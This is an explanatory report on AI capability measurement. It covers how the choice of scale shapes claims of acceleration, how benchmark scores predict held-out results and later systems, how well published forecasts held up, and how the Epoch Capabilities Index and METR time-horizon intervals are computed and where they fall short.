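The two sides are equal for every system and every benchmark, so no score could be evidence for one over the other. The scale can also bend the opposite way, as with R = 1 − e^(−C), which flattens out as C grows and never reaches 1.

The table shows a hypothetical frontier that rises by 0.55 units of C a year, and its expected scores on a benchmark with difficulty 1.1 and slope 2.

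| Year | Expected score | C | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.55 | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.10 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.65 | 5.2 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 90% | 2.20 | 9.0 | 0.89 |

With the same systems, dates and scores, progress is steady on the first scale, accelerates on the second and is stalling on the third.

METR's formula has the form of the second scale, with the horizon *h* in place of S and the task length *t* in place of K. The ECI's straight line and the exponential curve of time horizons are therefore roughly the same trend on two scales. This fits Ho and colleagues' finding that capability on their scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the horizon.

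The order of the systems, their predicted scores, and the time one developer needs to catch up with another are the same on all three scales. For example, if a rival's best system is expected to score 50% when the leader's is expected to score 90%, the rival is where the leader was two years earlier, whichever scale is used.

The relative size of two gaps changes with the scale. The gain from year 2 to year 4 equals the gain from year 0 to year 2 on the first scale, but is three times as large on the second and a third as large on the third. Claims such as "progress is speeding up" and "we are halfway there" therefore depend as much on the choice of scale as on AI.

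The choice of scale also affects forecasts, because people tend to extend trends in a straight line. Extending the line on the first scale gives a C of 2.75 in year 5. Repeating the latest yearly gain on the second scale gives an S of 12.8, which corresponds to a C of only 2.55. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.75 and a slope of 2, the first forecast predicts a score of 50% and the second 40%. The actual scores can show which forecast was better, but not which scale measures "true" capability.

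### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

In an essay written as a contractor for the research group Forethought, Lewis argues that AI has no measure of capability with a meaningful unit. Describing the speed of progress requires an interval scale, on which a step of a given size means the same everywhere, as a degree does on a thermometer. Saying that one system is twice as capable as another also requires a true zero.

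He argues that a score has to reflect the trait a test measures, and that this trait has to match what people care about. Loose connections are enough to rank students, so one who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four. But saying that the first student is 50% better would require both connections to be almost exact.

The size of the gaps between systems' ECI scores comes from the assumed curve. Epoch AI gives every benchmark the same S-shaped curve and lets only its position and steepness vary. On any one benchmark, going from 27% to 50% therefore takes about as much extra capability as going from 88% to 95%, whether the test consists of chess puzzles or science questions. Lewis sees no strong reason to expect this. A method called Mokken scaling drops the assumption and requires only that scores never fall as capability rises, but it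 can only rank the systems.

The Rasch model makes the stricter assumption that every question has the same slope. A step up in ability then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question, which gives the steps a definite meaning. But they still measure the odds of answering test questions correctly, and a system with a thousand times better odds on coding questions is not obviously a thousand times better at coding.

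Lewis argues that time horizons have the same problem, even though minutes have equal steps and a true zero. He puts the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 293 and 719 minutes, a difference of 426 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, this one version update would be a greater advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Even perfectly precise estimates could give this result, because on any exponential curve the growth over slightly more than one doubling time exceeds all the growth before it.

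He also suspects that the growth is exponential partly because the time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A steady rise in the difficulty of tasks that AI can do would then look exponential when measured in human hours.

Bending the ECI's scale would lose a useful property. On the first scale in the table, one S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched, describes every benchmark. On the other two, benchmarks with different slopes need curves of different shapes. It is reasonable to choose the scale that makes the rule simplest, and the choice would be more than a convention if the benchmarks really did share one shape.

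The evidence for a shared shape is weak, because a cut-off straight line fitted Ho and colleagues' data about as well as the logistic curve. Lewis accepts that swapping one for the other would change little, and he finds a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI values and the systems' ranks. But that swap changes the curve for all benchmarks at once, so it doesn't test whether the shape changes gradually as benchmarks get harder. A gradual change could turn a straight trend into a curved one.

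One commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* defends the index differently. If AI progress is linear, they argue, the ECI is more likely to show a straight line than the logarithm of the time horizon is, because a higher ECI requires progress on several benchmarks that are hard for other systems. The ECI's breadth is an advantage, but the argument depends on there being a scale on which progress could be linear, and Lewis disputes that there is one.

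The history of thermometers gives some hope that conflicting measures of AI capability can be reconciled. Early temperature scales disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand differently, and scientists settled on one scale only after a long exchange between theory and measurement. A reader of Lewis's essay adds that even the modern scale is not natural for every purpose, since cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Lewis thinks AI is at an earlier stage. Early thermometers differed by small distortions, whereas one AI measure rises in a straight line and another exponentially. AI also has few fixed points comparable to freezing and boiling.

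Others would use quantities whose units already mean something. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* favors time horizons, agents' profits and measured uplift over the percentage of a varied set of tasks. Lewis thinks money may be the least bad choice, because what people will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, even if it doesn't show how much more capable the system is. But a trend in meaningful units can still be unsafe to extrapolate. One commenter points out that if Anthropic's revenue growth continued for about three years, its revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output.

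People have some sense of distance as well as order. Lewis's example is that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. By the same kind of judgment, capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the power of 250. Such judgments rule out absurd scales but can't settle finer questions. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, although many users were more impressed by the earlier step. They suggested that the many systems released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis instead attributes the sizes of the steps to the statistical model's assumptions.

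One commenter says that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees with Lewis. If so, the published description of the ECI as linear is too strong. Lewis's argument is a convincing objection to inferring an acceleration, or the relative size of two jumps, directly from the index. It does not affect rankings, catch-up times or predicted scores.

### Whether progress really sped up in 2024

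A sudden change in the rate of progress is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the scale than a gradual one. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, when the frontier's growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A smooth change to the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so the rate still nearly doubles there. Only a change with a kink at that level of capability would remove the break.

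Lewis suggests how such a kink could arise. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, and so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, areas these models are good at. The common scale may therefore have shifted to favour their strengths. He finds that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty term in the fit.

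METR's data also show an acceleration in 2024, but Lewis doubts that this is independent confirmation. Around that time, the best systems moved from METR's single-step tasks to its longer tasks. Long tasks may separate systems more sharply, because a system has to get many steps right in a row. If its success rate on each step rises from 95% to 98%, its success rate on a task with 20 independent steps rises from 36% to 67%.

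Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The older benchmarks may have shallow estimated slopes just because most of the systems in the data score near the top of them. Another possibility is that the new benchmarks really are steeper, in which case the fit accounts for this correctly and the acceleration is real. A useful check would be to estimate each system's capability only from benchmarks older than the system. If the acceleration disappeared, that would strongly support Lewis's explanation, provided the smaller data set was still large enough to detect a change of that size.

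### The factor behind the tests is the capability one cares about

Even a perfect measure of what benchmarks have in common could measure the wrong thing. Ho and colleagues note that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, that benchmarks often lack realism, and that their capability number leaves out speed and price. While the best time horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of working programmers gave results ranging, by Lewis's summary, from 20% slower with AI to 20% faster, with many caveats. Someone who wanted to know how useful AI was to programmers would have learned little from the horizons alone.

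Jo and Wilson think evaluators should define capability before they calculate anything. A plain average and item response theory offer two possible definitions. The cognitive diagnostic model offers a third, which replaces the single ability with a list of skills and records which skills each question needs. Working out 3 + 4 − 1, for example, takes both addition and subtraction. The model also includes a chance that a system slips on a question it has the skills for, and a chance that it correctly guesses the answer to one it doesn't. If those chances are 10% and 20%, a system with both skills gets the sum right 90% of the time, and a system with only one of them gets it right 20% of the time. A fourth approach, the Bayesian network, also lets skills depend on each other.

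They applied all four to the same results, from seven small open systems on eight tasks that ranged from finding rhymes to recognising sarcasm. Each question came in several wordings. The plain average and item response theory gave mostly the same ranking but different gaps. One Qwen system had the same accuracy on the sarcasm task as on a task about sorting words into categories, yet its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm because the sorting questions were harder.

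The two skill-based models produced different estimates of the systems' skills. The systems did badly at recommending films, which the first model linked to social reasoning, so its estimate of that skill was low. The Bayesian network also linked the task to general world knowledge. It could attribute much of the failure to poor knowledge, and its estimate of the same systems' social reasoning was markedly higher.

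The experiment is small, and Jo and Wilson drew the links between tasks and skills by hand. Another team might have drawn them differently, which supports Jo and Wilson's point, because a developer's claim that a system is weak at social reasoning would depend on the links as well as the data. The rough agreement on rankings also fits the rescaling argument, in which a change of assumptions preserves order but not distances.

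Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish a short card with their results. On it, evaluators would state what a higher score is supposed to mean, what skills the tasks share, which conditions they varied or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under another theory.

Jo and Wilson consider two objections. The first is that developers need quick, simple numbers to improve their systems and can tolerate some vagueness about what the numbers mean. Jo and Wilson accept this for internal work, but scores rarely stay internal, and people later cite them as evidence of general progress or safety. The second objection is that a score only has to predict performance in use, whatever it measures. They agree that performance in use is the final test, but a stated theory would still help when a prediction fails, because it gives the evaluator something specific to check, such as whether the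 new task needs a skill that the benchmark never tested.

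## Testing the estimates on results they have not seen

Researchers cannot observe a system's true capability directly, so they can only check whether the estimate predicts results they did not use to make it. In a held-out test, they fit the statistical model to some of the results and measure how closely it predicts the rest.

Some of these tests are much harder to pass than others. In the easiest, the model predicts scattered held-out scores after being fitted to other scores for the same systems and benchmarks. It is harder to predict scores on a benchmark that was not used to estimate the systems' capabilities. It is harder still to fit the model to older or weaker systems and predict the scores of newer or stronger ones, as a forecaster has to do. The hardest test is to predict a different kind of outcome, such as success at long practical tasks from answers to exam questions.

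### Filling in a table of scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 systems on 133 benchmarks. Their table was 76.7% empty. They turned the percentages into logits and rescaled each benchmark's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With that rescaling, their method, BenchPress, predicts system *m*'s score on benchmark *b* as

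a_m + u_m1 v_b1 + u_m2 v_b2

Here a_m is the system's average over the benchmarks it was tested on. The two *u*'s describe the system and the two *v*'s describe the benchmark. Their products adjust the average for how well the system's strengths suit that benchmark.

They hid half of each system's known scores, predicted them from everything else, and repeated this with different random choices until they had about 20,000 predictions. The median error was 4.63 points, compared with about 10 points when they predicted the benchmark's average score for every system.

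Some prediction error is unavoidable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running the same test twice can change a score by one to three points, and that using different testing software can change it by more than five. Much of the remaining error may therefore be noise in the published scores.

Two adjustment terms predicted hidden scores better than one, and adding more made the predictions worse. As in other studies, the largest pattern in the table is general capability. The second largest separates coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics. This supports using slightly more than one number to predict particular scores.

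Many readers mainly want to know which of two systems did better. The completed table put pairs of systems in the right order on a benchmark 83.8% of the time, and 92.1% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart. It was less reliable at picking out the top systems, identifying 72.4% of those in the true top tenth on a typical benchmark.

The method also worked on tables that other groups had compiled, though its advantage varied. On HELM, a public collection of evaluations, its median error was 2.87 points, compared with 4.12 for guessing each benchmark's median. On Every Eval Ever, a community repository of results, its median error was 2.89 points, compared with 7.00 for guessing the median. On an August 2026 update of the original table, with 129 systems and 253 benchmarks, its median error was 4.43 points.

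Zeng and Papailiopoulos also had GPT-5.5 predict the hidden scores. For each one, they gave it the system's other scores and the results of the five most similar systems. Its median error was 4.70 with all names removed, almost the same as BenchPress's, and 3.50 with the names left in. The 3.50 is hard to interpret because GPT-5.5 may have made good use of other information about each system, or it may have reproduced some of the published scores from its training data.

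All these figures come from hiding published scores, and the cells that were empty from the start may differ from the ones researchers hid. If developers tend not to publish disappointing results, predictions for the empty cells will be too high on average, and no test on published scores will show it.

### Benchmarks with close relatives

A statistical model can predict scattered hidden scores accurately without estimating general capability, because most benchmarks are strongly correlated with at least one other. For example, LongFact-Concepts and LongFact-Objects, two sets of questions that measure how often systems make false claims, have a correlation of 0.997 across systems, so a system's score on one can be predicted from its score on the other. Across the 133 benchmarks, the median correlation between a benchmark and its closest match is 0.97.

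Some of those matches are accidents of small samples. GDPval, a test of professional work, has a correlation of 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of web searching, but only five systems had taken both. All five were among the best available, and the strongest overall tended to do best on both.

To see how much closely related benchmarks mattered, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every benchmark whose correlation with the target was 0.85 or more. The errors rose, and the increase was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Removing all the benchmarks in the target's own category, such as the other mathematics tests for a mathematics test, made no detectable difference. Apparently, a benchmark helps if it ranks systems in the same way as the target, whatever its subject.

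If every score on a benchmark is hidden, there are no data for estimating its two *v*'s in BenchPress, or its difficulty and slope in the equation of Ho and colleagues. Tests that hold out a benchmark therefore exclude it from the capability estimates but use some of the scores on it to learn how its scores relate to capability. For example, Kearns predicted the top fifth of scores on one set of problems from capabilities estimated on the other 18 sets.

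ADeLe, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, then uses these ratings to predict which questions a system will answer correctly. Since the ratings don't depend on any system's results, they are available even for a benchmark that no system has taken. In a study of 15 language models and 63 tasks, ADeLe's predictions were better than those of methods that work directly from a question's text, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks. However, someone has to define the 18 scales, and a poor choice of scales would limit what the method can predict.

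### Predicting systems released later

A newly released system has few scores, and the table contains only older systems to compare it with. To reproduce these conditions, Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose 27 systems released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to earlier systems, which numbered between 23 and 59. They then revealed a few of the new system's scores at random and predicted the others. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

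The last figure is too flattering, because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. This matters most for systems with few scores in total:

| System | Scores in the table | Error, one known | Error, five known | Error, ten known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
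| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores. If the ten known scores count as zero errors, the median error across all 21 is the smallest of the eleven real errors. The three systems with more than 60 scores give a better idea of the method's accuracy, because ten zeros affect their medians less. Their errors with ten known scores are between 4.2 and 5.7 points. Estimates this accurate can still help someone decide whether to run an expensive test, but the errors are about twice the headline figure.

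The same caution applies to the paper's best-known claim, that five benchmarks are enough to recover the rest of a system's scores to within 3.93 points. The five are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, a rating from the programming site Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. The 3.93 figure counts the errors on these five as zero. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose these benchmarks because they worked best on this table, and they warn that the result does not estimate how well the same five would work elsewhere.

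The large drop in error between one known score and five is more convincing. For GPT-5, the error fell from 14.0 points to 4.7, and only five of its 67 scores counted as zero. A few results from the new system add a lot of information that the results from 52 older systems did not provide.

Predictions for new systems are also more accurate when they are based on more recent systems. In another test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted the systems by release date and predicted scores for the newest third, using three known scores per system. Predictions based on the middle third had lower errors than those based on the oldest third (p = 0.002). Predictions were also better for systems whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of another system in the table.

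### Predicting stronger systems from weaker ones

A later system isn't necessarily stronger. The 27 systems above include GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano, small and cheap versions that were well behind the best systems of their time. At the frontier, a new system may be better than everything in the data, so a method that relies on similar systems may not find any.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for estimating a system's score on a full benchmark from its answers to at most 50 of the benchmark's questions. The study used 19 benchmarks, each with results on every question for at least 84 systems. The methods could use all the answers from some systems and estimated the scores of the others.

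The simplest method is to pick 50 questions at random and take the average. If a system would get half of a large benchmark right, this estimate has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Another method uses the known systems to fit a regression that predicts the full score from the answers to those 50 questions. When the known systems and the targets were a random split of the same group, the regression reduced the average error by 37%. It beat most of the other methods, some of which select the questions carefully or use item response theory.

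Zhang and colleagues then tried to predict the results of the best systems using only those of weaker ones. Most of the methods now did no better than the plain average. An example is the result on ImageNet, a test of image recognition. The regression more than halved the error when the known systems covered the whole range of ability. When the known systems all scored below 80%, it still helped for targets of similar strength, but its errors grew quickly for better ones.

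The regression learns how weaker systems' answers to 50 questions relate to their answers to the rest. A stronger system may not fit that pattern, for instance if it solves a type of question that none of the weaker ones could. The plain average avoids this problem because it doesn't use other systems' answers. Across all the benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues found that errors were larger when a target's answers were less similar to those of the known systems.

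One method that held up better adapts augmented inverse propensity weighting, a technique from other areas of statistics that uses the errors seen in a random sample to correct a prediction. Suppose weaker systems' results suggest that a new system will get 70% on the whole benchmark and 72% on the 50 sampled questions, and it actually gets 84% on those 50. The prediction for the sampled questions was 12 points too low, so the method adds 12 points to the prediction for the whole benchmark, giving 82%. This method consistently beat the plain average, even for stronger systems, but the gains were usually modest.

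Ruan and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion when they predicted scores across benchmarks. They fitted their formula to 47 systems trained with no more computing power than the smallest Llama 2 model, and tested it on 30 that had used more. For each target task, the expected score (one minus the error rate) is

(1 − h) + h σ( β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α )

S₁ to S₃ are the system's three components of capability, computed from its scores on standard benchmarks. The weights β, the constant α and *h* are estimated from the weaker systems, and *h* sets a floor of 1 − *h* under the expected score. In most of the experiments *h* was 1, so the floor was zero. The method therefore needs the stronger system's results on the standard benchmarks to predict how it will do on other tasks, using a relationship learned from weaker systems.

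Several of the targets were tasks that other researchers had called "emergent", because small systems seemed to do no better than chance at them and large ones suddenly did well. They included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and three-digit subtraction. Ruan and colleagues found that success at these tasks followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and that they could often predict where it would rise from systems that scored only slightly above chance.

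The fitted formulas show why the rise had looked sudden. To compare systems from different families, Ruan and colleagues express capability as the computing power a Llama 2 model would need to match it. On three-digit subtraction, a tenfold increase in this equivalent compute adds 5.5 to the logit of success, enough to raise the success rate from 6% to 94%. A researcher who tested only one system at each end of that range would see a sudden jump. On unscrambling words, the same increase adds only 2.0, enough to raise the success rate from 12% to 50%.

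Predictions from training compute or the number of parameters were mostly much worse than predictions from the three components. Ruan and colleagues moved the dividing line between weaker and stronger systems so that the stronger ones made up between 5% and 60% of the data. Over this range, the three components had a much lower total error than compute or size in seven of the eight set-ups they tried for the emergent tasks. Compute does badly because model families differ in how much capability they get from it. It did reasonably well on BIG-Bench Hard, perhaps because averaging over many tasks smooths out those differences.

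A researcher who tries many versions of a formula can end up with one that fits the test data by luck. Ruan and colleagues chose three components partly because that number predicted best in these experiments. To guard against a lucky fit, they published the fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 systems released in the meantime, including the largest Llama 3.1. The forecasts were accurate for the emergent tasks and somewhat off for school mathematics problems without step-by-step prompting, though still better there than forecasts based on compute.

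The two studies' conclusions can be reconciled because they compared their methods with different baselines. Zhang and colleagues used a plain average of the new system's own answers on the same benchmark, which is hard to beat. Ruan and colleagues used compute, which does not reflect how well a developer used it. Predicting from other benchmarks is clearly better than predicting from compute. But if someone can run even 50 random questions from the benchmark itself, the weaker systems' results add little.

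Zeng and Papailiopoulos adapted the method of Ruan and colleagues to their sparse table and got a median error of 5.94 points, compared with 4.63 for BenchPress. Ruan's method needs a fixed set of benchmarks with scores for nearly every system. When they met this requirement by first filling in the missing scores, its error rose to 12.17. They accept, however, that Ruan's method is better for predicting a system much stronger than any in the data.

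### Predicting another kind of outcome

The benchmarks in these tests mostly consist of questions with short answers, but people also want to know how systems will do at work that takes many steps. Ruan and colleagues tried to predict this using AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a system takes a series of actions, such as operating a database or navigating a website. For each collection, they fitted their formula to the weaker systems and predicted the scores of the top tenth of systems from ordinary benchmarks. The predictions were close, and the programming test HumanEval had a large weight in both sets of predictions.

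This evidence is weak because the top tenth contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. When Ruan and colleagues held out the top fifth on AgentBench instead, the formula somewhat underestimated the stronger systems but got the general trend right.

The formula that Ho and colleagues use to convert capability into a time horizon provides another test of this type. Its estimates for two Claude systems were off by roughly a factor of two. An error of that size equals about four months of progress, which is tolerable for tracking a trend over years but too large for comparing two current systems.

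Daily work resembles the benchmarks less than METR's tasks do. Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 on its index in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5. If the horizon doubles about every 4.5 points, Astra's should be about 14 times GPT-5's 3.6 hours, or roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's figures for its agents on real research tasks in October 2026 imply a horizon of about 2.2 hours. This comparison is crude, because it goes well beyond the range in which METR's estimates are reliable and the two horizons are based on different people's working speeds. But they differ by more than a factor of 20, which suggests that a formula fitted to benchmark tasks needs a separate check before it is used to predict performance on the job.

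### Forecasts that have come due

Hiding old results and predicting them is a weaker test than real forecasting, because the researcher already knows the results and can adjust the predictions to fit them. Publishing a forecast before the results exist prevents this.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, made a forecast in February 2025. It first compared six simple methods on past results for 38 systems. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from a system's release date or training compute. Others first predicted an intermediate measure of capability, such as the first principal component or a chess-style rating based on users' votes, and used that to predict the score. For its forecast, Apollo predicted the rating from the release date, then the score from the rating. It forecast that at the beginning of 2026, systems with little elicitation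 would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would score 87%.

The forecast for the best agents was somewhat too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and nearly the same for Claude Opus 4.6 the following February. The forecast for systems with little elicitation was much too low, because the best systems were by then solving roughly three quarters of the problems with a minimal set-up. Apollo had warned that its method did not account for reasoning models and might be too cautious. Reasoning models can do some of the planning and checking that once required an elaborate set-up, which may be why the gap between the two kinds of result was about six points instead of the 33 Apollo expected.

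Faulty questions probably explain part of the other error. If they cap legitimate scores at about 84%, as OpenAI's audit implies, no system could have legitimately reached 87%. Apollo could not have known this a year before the audit. A curve that rises to 100% will overshoot on any benchmark whose real ceiling is lower, and the error grows as systems approach that ceiling.

A second check is to compare the trend on the common scale with later scores. Ho and colleagues' trend of 0.55 units a year is roughly 13 points a year on Epoch AI's index. Extending it from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives about 164 for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra reached 167. The trend's 95% interval, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, gives a range of about 162 to 167. These figures are approximate because the conversion between the two scales is rough. The actual rise was about 16 points a year, so the trend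 was a little too slow but predicted most of the increase.

The forecast was further off by November. It was about 166 for that month, with 170 at the top of the interval, but the record on Globaia's chart of Epoch AI's data is 174. September's excess of three points could easily be scatter around an unchanged trend, since the best ten systems at the time of the original study were spread over about five points. November's excess of eight points is harder to explain that way, although changes between Epoch AI's successive fits may account for some of it.

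The forecast depends more on the trend's starting date than on the formula. The rate that Ho and colleagues found after April 2024, 0.69 units a year, would have given a forecast of about 168 for September 2026, which is almost exactly right. Extending the earlier rate of 0.35 units a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 would have given about 140 for August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 150.

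That second forecaster's formula had described the previous period well but would have missed half of the rise. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and no one could have predicted them from earlier benchmark scores. Testing the slow trend on held-out systems from before that date would have made it look reliable, because those systems would have been of the same kind as the ones used to fit it.

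## How uncertainty is computed and reported

The record ECI of November 2026 was above the 95% interval around Ho and colleagues' extended trend. They may still have calculated the interval correctly, because it allows for the scatter of past systems around a straight line but not for a change in the line's slope or for later changes to the index. Every published interval leaves out some kinds of error, and two intervals of the same width can leave out very different ones.

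Estimates of capability can be wrong for four main reasons. Testers use only some of the possible tasks, and another selection would give a different result. Measurements are noisy, because a system's score varies from run to run and people take different amounts of time over the same task. The curve chosen to link capability to success may be wrong. And the tasks may not measure what the reader wants to know.

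More testing reduces only some of these errors. Epoch AI runs most systems 16 times on GPQA Diamond and shows the average score with one standard error on either side. One system averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Others had reported different scores for the same system, which Epoch AI attributes to differences in settings. A hundred more runs with the same settings would have narrowed the interval without explaining the disagreement. An interval of one standard error on either side contains the true average only about two-thirds of the time, so it looks more precise than a 90% or 95% interval from the same data.

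### Error bars, resampling and Bayesian intervals

To find the error bar on a system's estimated capability, Ho and colleagues shift the capability away from its best-fit value until the fit's total error has risen by 5%. The size of that shift is the error bar. They do the same for each benchmark's difficulty. A long bar means that the scores hardly constrain the estimate, as with the newest and hardest benchmarks.

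These bars don't correspond to a fixed probability, and their width in standard errors depends on the number of scores in the table. If the errors are independent and normally distributed and all the other estimates stay fixed, moving an estimate by about √(0.05*n*) standard errors raises the squared error by 5%, where *n* is the number of scores. That is two standard errors for 80 scores, which gives roughly a 95% interval, but about eight for the 1,324 scores in the paper's table. The bars show which estimates are better supported than others, but they can't be read as 95% confidence intervals.

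METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates the effect of having drawn a different set of tasks. Its suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. For each system, METR draws families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and attempts within each chosen task, in the same way (a system typically makes eight attempts at each task). It refits the curve to this new data set and records the time horizon. It repeats this process many times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the recorded horizons.

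The bootstrap draws whole families of tasks because a system that solves one task in a family will often solve the others, so twenty similar tasks provide much less evidence than twenty unrelated ones. But it can only reuse tasks already in the suite, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours, so the interval can't show how results on longer tasks would change the estimate.

METR's intervals are wide enough to overlap for many pairs of systems, including some whose order is not in doubt. According to a reply to the critical essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, most of the width comes from the task suite, which all the systems share. If the suite's long tasks happen to be unusually easy, every system's horizon comes out too long, but the better system still has the longer one. A proper comparison of two systems would use the same resampled tasks for both each time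 and record the ratio of their horizons. METR resamples separately for each system, so its published intervals don't provide that comparison.

The change of task suite in January 2026 partly tested the intervals. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems, and the new values were generally inside the old intervals. This is mildly reassuring, although the two suites share many tasks.

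Epoch AI computes the ECI's intervals with a Bayesian method. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data. For capability and difficulty, the prior is flat over a very wide range, so the estimates depend almost entirely on the scores. A computer then draws thousands of complete sets of values, each with a capability for every system and a difficulty, slope and noise level for every benchmark. Sets that make the actual scores more probable are drawn more often. A system's interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its capability across the draws, so it contains 90% of them. Because each draw includes both capabilities and difficulties, the intervals also reflect uncertainty about the difficulty of the benchmarks each system was tested on.

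Epoch AI gives o1 an ECI of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI rescales every draw to put them at exactly 130 and 150, but their capabilities aren't known any better than those of other systems. Every other interval describes a system's position relative to these two, so it also includes uncertainty about Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

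The separate indices for software engineering and mathematics combine both approaches. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes taking about 1,000 draws of the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, resampling each system's results in the field ten times per draw, and refitting its capability after each resample. A system needs results on only two benchmarks in a field to get a value. With two results, a quarter of the resamples contain only the first, a quarter only the second, and half contain both. The interval's width then depends heavily on how far apart the two results are, so the interval will be too narrow if they agree by chance.

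The table shows which errors each interval covers.

| Interval | Choice of tasks | Noise | Choice of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons, 95% | Yes, for tasks like those in the suite | In the AI's attempts, but not in the human times | No |
| ECI, 90% | Partly | Yes, in the scores | No |
| ECI for one field, 90% | Yes, for benchmarks like those in the field | Yes, in the scores | No |
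| Ho and colleagues' yearly trend, 95% | No | In how systems scatter around the line | No |

The ECI's noise term includes a system's surprisingly good or bad results on particular benchmarks, so its interval allows for the luck of having chosen one benchmark instead of another, as long as the missing benchmarks resemble those in the index. None of the intervals covers doubt about whether the tasks measure the right thing, and no calculation from the scores alone could. For instance, if Lewis is right that capability has no natural unit, even a narrow interval around a ten-point gap doesn't show how large an improvement that is.

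### A mistake that the intervals could not show

The best evidence on how much the other choices matter is a note METR published in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured horizon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had described the task suite as nearly saturated, even after it was enlarged. Few tasks were too hard for Claude Opus 4.6, so its estimate depended more on the analysis than earlier systems' estimates had.

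The note begins with the mistake behind that month's correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. For each system, METR meant to find the horizon and slope that made the observed successes and failures most probable. Until 3 March 2026, its program instead maximised

10 × (log-likelihood) − β²

where the log-likelihood measures how probable the curve makes the results, and β is the slope. The second term is a regularisation penalty, like the one in Ho and colleagues' fit, and it made all the curves slightly too flat.

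For a strong system, most tasks are shorter than its horizon. A flatter curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the 50% horizon is too long. For a weak system, the 50% horizon tends to be too short. The 80% horizons were too short for nearly all systems. METR corrected this by changing the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The published intervals didn't reveal the problem because every resample was fitted in the same faulty way.

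### Different curves through the same results

METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the results, mainly because failures on easy tasks distort its usual logistic curve. That curve makes success on very short tasks almost certain, but real systems sometimes fail them. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by −ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted chance of success, which is 0.7 when *p* is 50% and 6.9 when *p* is 99.9%. A few failures on very short tasks are enough to flatten the whole curve, including the part near 50%, where the tasks are hours long.

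One alternative multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so even the easiest task has a 1 in 200 chance of failure. Another minimises squared errors, which limits the influence of any single failure. Others don't fit a formula and instead, for example, average the success rates on all tasks whose length is within a factor of two of a given length.

For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable versions of the curve give 50% horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about 2. Across recent systems, the alternatives to METR's usual curve mostly lower the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and raise the 80% horizon, by up to 100%. METR's estimates are therefore near one end of the range, and its 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is more likely to be too high than too low as an account of these results.

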